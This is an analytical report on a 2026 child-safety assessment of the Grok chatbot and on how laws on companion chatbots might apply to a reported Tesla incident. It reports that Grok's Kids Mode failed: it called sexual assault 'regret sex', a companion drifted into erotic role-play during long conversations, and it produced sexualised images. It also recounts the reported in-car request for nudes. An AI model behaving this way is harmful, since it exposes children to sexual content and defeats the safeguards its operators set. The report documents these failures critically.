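The testers tried text, voice, images, video and Grok's "companions", which are animated characters that simulate a friendship or romance with the user. The voice tests included the default, Conspiracy and Romantic modes. They ran each type of test with Kids Mode on and off, and used both free and paid plans. They avoided elaborate jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a chatbot's safeguards) because most teenagers wouldn't know them.

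The app asked for the user's age, but the website never did. Teenagers who gave their real age in the app got a restricted version with default chat, the two children's voice modes and one companion, a cartoon red panda called Good Rudi. Those who entered an adult's birth date got the full version. Mentioning classes or parents did not change what Grok would discuss, although it occasionally asked users to confirm that they were 18.

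### What happened in Kids Mode

Kids Mode did not keep sexual or abusive material out. The examples that Common Sense Media published include these:

- Grok answered an ambiguous prompt from a 14-year-old's account by describing sexual assault as "regret sex".
- It told another such account a cruel joke about obese people on request.
- In long conversations, Good Rudi began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and to engage in erotic role-play.
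- The image generator produced sexualised pictures.

Another example is closer to what Nasser described. Grok said it would watch a teenage user's content on OnlyFans, a site best known for sexual material that people sell to subscribers. Common Sense Media lists this among the Kids Mode failures but doesn't say whether the mode was on or show the earlier messages in the conversation. The tester probably brought up OnlyFans first, in which case Grok was going along with a sexual subject, whereas in Nasser's account Grok introduced the subject during a chat about soccer.

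The testers also noticed that Grok tended to complete ambiguous prompts provocatively and to respond to "edgy" remarks with attempts at wit. This pattern is more useful for judging the soccer conversation than any single shocking reply. If Landymore is right that Grok and the boy were making fun of Messi, the chat had the kind of tone that drew crude answers in the tests.

Common Sense Media rated Grok an "unacceptable" risk overall and on seven of its eight principles. It rated Grok "high risk" on the eighth, responsible use of data. It advised parents not to let teenagers use Grok at all.

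The assessment gives no failure rate. Common Sense Media says in its web summary that the full document contains "every test prompt and result", but the document has a selection of screenshots and no count of conversations or failures. Its one large number, nearly 6,700 sexualised images an hour on X, comes from Bloomberg. Publishing the worst replies is a fair way to show that failures can happen, but a reader can't tell whether Kids Mode failed in one conversation out of three or one out of three hundred, a difference that matters a lot to a parent.

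The assessment's claim that Grok has no meaningful parental controls is also too strong. Parents had been able to lock Kids Mode in the app since August 2025, although the lock may have been of little use given how Kids Mode performed.

### The response to the assessment

Common Sense Media (2026) announced the results on 27 January. Robbie Torney, who leads its AI assessments, called Grok "among the worst we've seen" and said "Kids Mode doesn't work". X did not respond to Education Week's request for comment (Klein, 2026, *‘Grok’ Chatbot Is Bad for Kids, Review Finds*), and xAI does not appear to have answered the findings publicly.

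Torney told Klein that provocative answers were "a feature, not a bug" of Grok. The persona instructions that became public in August 2025 support this for some characters but are weaker evidence about Grok's default behaviour. The same is true of Klein's examples. When one tester complained about an English teacher, Grok replied that the education department trains teachers to "gaslight" students. That sounds very much like Conspiracy mode, but the article doesn't say which mode produced it, so readers may take it for ordinary Grok.

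### How far the results apply to a Tesla

The tests began soon after the drive and used Grok models from about the same period. They included voice conversations, and several of the tested modes share names with personalities in the car. They show that xAI's safeguards failed even for accounts that openly belonged to 14-year-olds. Grok was probably not much more careful in a car, where it had no information about the user's age, so the tests make Nasser's account more plausible.

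Common Sense Media's testing does not confirm Nasser's account. It found that the @grok account on X was looser than the app and more tolerant of stereotypes and abuse. Grok's behaviour therefore depended on where people used it, and the version in the car could have been stricter or looser than either. The testers also don't mention the Gork voice, and their youngest imaginary user was 13, a year older than Nasser's son.

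Much of the assessment covered features that the car does not have. Wiltshire found that Grok in the British Tesla could not generate images or video, so one of the worst Kids Mode failures could not happen there. Published lists of the car's features do not include the companions.

Journalists have tested Grok inside Teslas, but they spoke to it as adults. Wiltshire's test in March 2026 is the most detailed. In April a CNBC reporter rode with the owner of a Model Y in the New York area. According to the South Korean technology site Digital Today, which summarised the story, Grok could respond to anyone's voice and had a mode for adult conversation, which raised concerns about children's access. Neither test shows how Grok answers a child. A useful test would use a child's voice, or a convincing imitation, from the back seat with the adult mode turned off, and report how many conversations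 it took to get a bad reply.

### Why a car is different from a phone

Everyone in a family car shares one chatbot, so the owner's age can't be used to tell which passenger is talking. An age entered at sign-up is more likely to match the user's on a phone, which usually belongs to one person.

The speaker is also shared, so if Grok says something sexual to one passenger, everyone in the car hears it, including a visiting child whose parents may not know that the car has a chatbot. A parent can choose settings for a 12-year-old son, but the same settings apply to his 10-year-old friend.

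The driver is the natural person to supervise a child's conversation with a car's chatbot, but is also the least able to do it. Nasser could hear the conversation, but she couldn't safely read a menu to check which voice or setting her son had chosen. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told CNBC that chatbot conversations unrelated to the road are "a clear distraction", according to Digital Today. Having to police a child's conversation while driving is presumably even more distracting.

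The car is safer than a phone in one respect, because an adult is normally listening. Nasser says she heard the remark as it happened. On a phone, a teenager can talk to a companion for weeks without a parent knowing, and Good Rudi's failures came in long conversations. An adult in the car can't prevent the first bad reply but can probably end the conversation before many more follow.

That advantage may disappear in Tesla's driverless cars. In *Tesla Cybercab and Robotaxi*, Wilson (2026) reported in October that both services now include a Grok assistant for tasks during the ride. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or driver, so a young passenger travelling alone would have no adult listening. However, Wilson describes the assistant as a tool for automating tasks, and it may not offer voices like Gork.

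Other carmakers have added chatbots, including Volvo, Rivian, Mercedes-Benz and BMW, according to Digital Today. Wiltshire calls earlier in-car AI "pretty tame" and gives the example of ChatGPT in Volkswagens, which lacks Grok's connection to the car's systems. He is comparing what the assistants can do. Neither he nor Digital Today compares age limits or content filters, so their accounts don't show that a child is safer in a Volkswagen.

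### California's law on companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, directly addresses sexual content and minors. The governor signed it on 13 October 2025, four days before the reported date of Nasser's drive, and it took effect in January 2026. It protects users in California, so it could not have applied to a conversation in Toronto. Tesla also sells Grok-equipped cars in California, which raises the question of whether the law would cover the same conversation there.

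The conversation would first have to count as one with a "companion chatbot". SB 243 defines this as AI that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Tesla could argue that Grok in the car doesn't meet this definition, because Wiltshire found that it remembered nothing between sessions. That argument could succeed, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that SB 243, unlike a New York law from the same year, does not refer to a chatbot's ability to retain user history. It would also be hard to argue that a product with Therapist and Romantic personalities can't meet social needs.

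The exclusion for voice assistants probably wouldn't help Tesla either. It covers only a stand-alone speaker and voice command interface that doesn't sustain a relationship or produce output likely to provoke an emotional response. This is much narrower than the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, "stand-alone consumer devices such as voice-activated assistants", which might seem to include a talking car. A car is not obviously a stand-alone speaker, and a character that insults people for entertainment is meant to provoke a response. The law firm ZwillGen also reads the exclusions narrowly, as applying only to systems that can't engage with emotional or sensitive subjects.

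If the law does apply, its strongest protections cover only a user whom the operator "knows is a minor". In guest mode nobody gives an age, so xAI and Tesla could say they didn't know. A child's voice might be a clue, but the law doesn't explicitly require anyone to listen for it. A company therefore has fewer duties if it never asks who is speaking, which is the biggest gap for a car full of children.

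If the company did know the user was a minor, it would have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct". SB 243 takes its definition of sexually explicit conduct from federal criminal law, which covers sexual acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, but not necessarily ordinary nudity. "Why don't you send me some nudes?" is also phrased as a question, so it may not count as "directly stating". A lawyer for the family would reply that it plainly urges the child to do something sexual, and a court might well agree. Even then, the law requires only reasonable measures, so one bad reply would not automatically break it.

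The provision most useful for Nasser's complaint requires operators to tell all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, whether or not the operators know anyone's age. The notice has to appear in whatever format people use to reach the chatbot, which would seem to include a car's screen. A parent who saw it might have been more cautious about a voice called "lazy male", though such notices are easy to tap past.

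Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The family would have to show an injury, and without a recording they would also have trouble proving what Grok said.

California added to these rules in September 2026 with SB 1119, one of 13 online safety bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the same day. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. The time limits and alerts would not have affected the Tesla conversation, which was short, cheerful and about soccer, and took place while the mother was in the front seat.

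### Federal and Canadian rules

At the federal level, the United States had proposals and an inquiry. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered xAI and six other companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Such orders gather information for a study and don't restrict what a chatbot may say. Tesla was not among the companies.

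The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, fits Nasser's account better than SB 243 does. As introduced, it would make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing of, or recklessly disregarding, a risk that it will solicit sexual conduct from minors. Liability would depend on what the company knew about its product, not whether it knew the user's age. That difference would matter a great deal in a car without logins, where the company may not know who is speaking.

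Congress was still divided on children's online safety in the summer of 2026. In June, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described states as filling a gap Congress had left. In August, a Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots, setting up a conflict with a package the House had already passed. Several senators called the House version "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

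Canada's rules matter most for a Toronto family, and in October 2025 they offered little help. A federal online harms bill, aimed mainly at social media, had died that January when the parliamentary session ended. Canada's federal privacy law governs how companies handle personal information, so it could apply to any recording of the children's voices. Common Sense Media lists voice prints among the data that xAI collects in voice mode, and found no special protections for minors' data. A complaint about the voice data would be reasonable, especially on behalf of the visiting friend, but it would not address Grok's remark.

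### The lawsuits over sexualised images

Most of the legal action against Grok in 2026 concerns sexual images that users asked it to make. Around the new year, people on X used Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Yildirim (2026), in *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It*, counted at least three class actions by August. In November two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Walker (2026), in *Elon Musk's Tech Empire Hit With Double Lawsuit*, identifies the states as Virginia and Oregon. New Mexico then sued Musk personally along with xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the companies ignored staff warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk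 himself* (2026). Even if the states won on every claim, that would not show that Grok makes sexual remarks to children unprompted.
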